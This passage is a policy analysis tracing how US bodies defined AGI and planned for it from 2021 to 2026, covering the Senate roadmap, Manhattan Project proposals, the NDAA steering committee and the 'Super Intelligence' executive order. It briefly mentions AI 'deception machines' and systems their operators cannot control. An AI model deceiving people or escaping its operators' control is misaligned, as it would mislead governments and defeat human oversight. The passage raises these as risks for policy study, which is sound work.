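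Common sense is harder to measure, but test scores have risen a lot. On HellaSwag, a test in which a system picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, GPT-3 scored about 79%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 95% in March 2023, which is roughly the human level. A multiple-choice test does not prove that a system will foresee the consequences of its own actions, which was the part of common sense the commission emphasized. But the improvement does mean that the commission's comparison with humans needed revising within about two years.

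Whether the draft's timeline was wrong depends on what the members meant by "breakthroughs". If they meant methods that would take AI well beyond narrow expertise, which is how the paragraph defines the goal, the forecast soon proved wrong. Judging by GPT-3, the main method already existed when they wrote it. If they meant AI that can do everything a person can, as in the 2019 definition, it is too early to judge the forecast, because "decades" would run to at least 2041 and less than six years have passed.

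Expert forecasts have moved closer even on the stricter reading. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the combined estimate gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review with recommendations for US policy, offers no definitive timeline, on the grounds that such precision would be misleading. It instead separates three dates that a single forecast tends to combine and that the commission covered in one sentence: when someone first demonstrates a capability, when organizations start using it, and when it transforms society.

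## How AGI entered US policy documents after 2021

In May 2024, three years after the NSCAI's final report, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked Congress to work out what AGI meant. The group had held nine forums the previous autumn with more than 150 experts, including Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the NSCAI's former executive director. After the forums, the senators wrote a roadmap listing the AI topics they wanted Senate committees to study or legislate on.

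"Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", the roadmap published by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group in May 2024, did not define AGI or predict when it would arrive. It said there was "not widespread agreement on the definition of AGI or threshold" for reaching it. It asked Senate committees to define the term with help from experts, estimate how likely AGI was and how much risk it would bring, and base a policy framework on the answers. It also called for intelligence agencies to monitor rivals' progress towards AGI over the long term.

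Two other proposals in the roadmap did not use the term AGI, and Congress could carry out both without defining it. The senators favored rules based on what AI models can do, with substitute measures where tests could not yet assess an ability directly. They also wanted a way to decide when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department restricts nuclear weapons data.

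The senators adopted the NSCAI's spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense, and told committees to consider its advice on keeping adversaries from using AI to make bioweapons. They did not cite the commission on AGI. Its January 2021 draft had said breakthroughs were decades away, while the senators stressed how little anyone knew.

### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

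Six months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, did define AGI and recommended a race to build it. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 report, describes AGI as systems that at least match human abilities in every kind of mental work and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

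The two halves of this definition set different standards. A system that equaled the best human chemists, lawyers and programmers would meet the first but not the second, which is closer to what researchers usually call superintelligence. Early reports in MeriTalk, a trade news site, and The Washington Times (2024) quoted the definition with an even stronger verb, "usurp", in place of "surpass". With either verb, the standard is far higher than the NSCAI's 2021 goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise.

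In the first of its report's 32 recommendations, the US-China commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority level for defense orders, so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders before others. The recommendation has no budget, target date or safety condition, and it does not mention the NSCAI, which had advised Congress on the subject three years earlier.

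The argument for the program rests on first-mover advantage. The chapter opens by claiming that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the same case for the proposal, saying that countries quick to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted that balance. The chapter also describes how China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national program and later used state funding to develop a quantum telephone network and a record-setting supercomputer. If AGI is as powerful as the definition implies, coming second could be very damaging. The proposal also had favorable politics, as Axios (2025), which interviewed two members about the plan, noted a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

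The chapter's key findings on AI, however, compare the two countries on chips, cloud computing, models and data. They never mention AGI, and they do not show that China was racing to build it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later paper by the US-China commission's staff, described a different Chinese strategy. It repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but contrasted it with "general AI", the term in Chinese policy documents, which covers broadly capable systems without requiring them to match human intelligence. According to Luong, China expects to lead through wide adoption of AI, especially in manufacturing, rather than through one breakthrough model. Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to US limits on chip exports. In testimony to a House committee that April, Chan (2026) said outright that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

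At least two research institutes in Beijing openly aim to build AGI. This makes China a serious participant in AGI research, but it is weak evidence of a national race.

Another objection is that the Manhattan Project was secret, centralized and run by the government, while AI research is largely open, international and private. Panelists at a September 2025 meeting on AGI therefore thought a state-led effort to build it would be infeasible and might backfire, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). This objection counts more against the proposal's name than against its details, under which the government would have paid and supplied private companies without putting the work in a government laboratory.

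The objection that a crash program could start a race is harder to answer. Announcing one gives rival countries a reason to start their own and domestic developers a reason to cut their testing short. Schmidt himself opposed an AGI Manhattan Project in a March 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy, written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that China would not wait while the United States tried to gain a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project.

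### The commission's former staff shorten the timeline

By then Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), had asked for several such projects. SCSP, which Bajraktari leads, is a private body, so its papers are not US policy, but they show how much the views of some people from the NSCAI had changed.

In September 2024, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, wrote that many on their team had been following AGI since their early days at the commission. They described three trends that they expected to lead to it:

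- Large language models would keep improving as companies built bigger ones.
- Researchers would combine these models with better planning, memory, reasoning and tools for acting on their own.
- The technologies underneath, such as chips, data centers, networks and energy, would improve enough to lift everything that runs on them.

The third trend is the commission's AI stack, and the paper uses that term. The first trend is new, since the commission had not identified larger models as a main route to progress. Maykish and colleagues expected the three trends to advance together and reinforce one another. They also noted that data labeling had held machine learning back in 2021 but that AI systems could now label data themselves.

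Their timeline was also much shorter. In an update that November, they expected leaps towards more powerful AI within 12 to 18 months. They reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI could come as soon as 2025, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested 2026 or 2027 and warned against fixating on a particular day.

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) addressed a memo to the President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, which included the forecast that "the next level of AGI is expected to be here this year". This is more modest than it sounds, because "level" refers to a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind, who had already classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI. The next level up is "competent", which means performing at least as well as a typical skilled adult across most mental tasks. SCSP did not name the level it expected or a test for reaching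 it, and it acknowledged that "virtuoso" AGI, near the top of the scale, had not arrived.

SCSP's evidence for its "this year" forecast was weak. The footnote cites a blog post by Altman, whose company was trying to build AGI, and a magazine article by Bajraktari himself. The AGI paragraph in the 2021 draft had also relied on weak sources, so the later forecast was bolder but not much better supported.

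SCSP's memo went well beyond that paragraph. SCSP wanted several "Manhattan-styled programs" running in parallel, reasoning that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the country could afford more than one attempt. It proposed a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge and the President's AI czar overseeing the work. A steering committee, modeled on the committee of scientists that drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, would have six months to start the work. SCSP also asked for a national infrastructure bank and for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries used against the United States.

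The memo cites the NSCAI's final report once, on the threat from biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and propaganda. It does not use the report as evidence that AGI was near or take up the report's call for research on value alignment. The memo's protective measures deal with theft, foreign attack and the spread of dangerous technology. None addresses an American system that its own operators cannot control, which is a serious gap in a plan to build AGI quickly.

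SCSP mainly changed the timing and urgency. The 2021 draft had already urged the country to work towards more general AI, and four years of rapid progress made a shorter timeline reasonable. But a forecast measured in months makes it more important to know how to control such a system, and the memo contains less on that subject than the report did.

### An action plan without AGI and a law with it

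The Trump administration left the term AGI out of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A week later, CNAS's commentary *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission. It called AGI an "arbitrary term" that has no clear definition and interests industry insiders but does not help in deciding how the country should develop and use AI. It also argued that predictions of imminent AGI frighten parents, students and teachers into hastily adopting AI tools, which brings the laboratories more users, data and revenue. CNAS wanted policymakers to focus on careful, evidence-based adoption.

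The complaint about definitions is fair. The US-China commission's definition requires superhuman ability at every task, while a 2022 chatbot counts as an early form of AGI on SCSP's scale. An official who read both could conclude that AGI was either already here or a long way off. The point about incentives is also reasonable, though a company's commercial interest in a prediction does not make the prediction false.

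Although the Action Plan omitted the term "AGI", it called for government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. It used the word "frontier" for these models. A frontier model is one of the best at a given time, so there will always be some, whether they can write a decent essay or run a company. Governments also need a way to describe fixed levels of ability, particularly if they want to prepare for a level that no model has reached.

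On 31 July, the day after the CNAS commentary, a senator introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department, as LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) records. Congress included a version of the committee in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law that December. The act renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but its duties still included AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a legal commentary, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and considered this one among the most notable.

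The text of section 1535, which AGORA reproduces, gives the committee work to do on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". Its members must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems
- forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips modeled on the brain
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against its use
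- work out how advanced AI would affect military commanders, and how people could override it

The list is more balanced than the previous winter's proposals. Congress asked for technical and ethical guardrails as well as adoption, and it did not order the department to build AGI or compete with anyone to build it first.

Congress also gave no timeline for AGI and did not define it, although the Senate working group had asked for a better definition 19 months before the term became law. Section 1535 uses the five-part definition of AI from 2018, which is too broad to help define AGI. Leaving AGI undefined would be a serious fault in a law that punished companies for building it, since nobody could tell when they had broken the law. It does less harm in a law about planning, because the committee can study several possible meanings. But the members will have to choose some measure of what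 it means to "approach" AGI, or each military service may prepare for something different.

The section does not mention the NSCAI, but the committee's design resembles one the NSCAI had proposed. That proposal was for a steering committee on emerging technology, with the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the second-ranking military officer among its chairs. The same two officials co-chair the new body. Congress may have drawn on that model or simply chosen the officials best placed to coordinate the department.

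The secretary of defense had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, which will be the first required public account of the committee's findings. The committee has less than two years to plan for AGI, whose arrival date is unknown, because its legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

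### Measuring abilities instead of waiting for AGI

The September 2025 meeting on AGI produced a practical alternative to a single definition. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, held it in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the report. The institute had been among the groups that pressed the NSCAI about AGI in 2020. About 80 people attended, including members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu.

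The speakers described AGI differently. One imagined "millions of programmers" whose output depended only on computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that could leave governments and armies unsure what to believe. A third meant a system that could greatly speed up AI research itself. These descriptions point to different dangers, which call for different preparations. A labor department would worry about the programmers, an intelligence agency about the deception machines, and anyone concerned with losing control of AI about the faster research.

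The Federation of American Scientists suggested that agencies define advanced AI by particular abilities and watch for signs that systems are acquiring them. Its examples were automating a large share of research and development, working independently for long periods, and contributing substantially to military or strategic decisions. These abilities are likely to arrive at different times. A model might do months of programming unaided but still be unreliable at planning a military operation, so an agency waiting for a single AGI milestone could miss the change that matters to it.

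The approach still requires hard decisions about how much research counts as a large share and how long a system must work alone before it becomes a concern. But officials can test and revise such limits much more easily than a phrase like "every task". The participants also thought governments should prepare without waiting for agreement on when AGI will arrive. They favored war games, independent testing, and a coordination center modeled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center, all of which would be useful even if AGI took decades.

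The report leaves open whether to drop the term, and policy analysts have kept using it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China without judging if or when it will emerge. It defines AGI as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is looser than the US-China commission's definition. This use of the term is sensible because analysts can use a scenario to explore the effects of very general AI without settling exactly what counts as AGI, whereas a legal duty or a spending program needs a test that people can apply.

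### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026), the instruction covers official communications and documents other than statutes. Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate industry accord the same day.

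Researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. In a paper for the September 2025 meeting, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists defined it as AI that exceeds human abilities across virtually all domains, and wrote that no such system existed. Under the order, anything already classed as AI becomes Super Intelligence, including an agency's junk-mail filter. The new name does not indicate how capable a system is, and it removes the usual term for systems more capable than AGI. The NSCAI had at least distinguished ordinary AI from more general AI.

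Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions in place for the time being. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the President also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. Congress would have to pass any new statutory definition. The law would cover the same systems as before if Congress attached the new name to one of the two existing definitions of AI, but a definition that required superhuman ability would exclude most of the AI that agencies use.

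In the meantime, officials must use both sets of terms. The Defense Department's steering committee keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its name because Congress put it there, and its January report must cover "artificial general intelligence" because the law uses that term. The department may have to explain in the same document that the armed forces already use Super Intelligence but that it is still preparing for AGI, even though "Super Intelligence" sounds more advanced.
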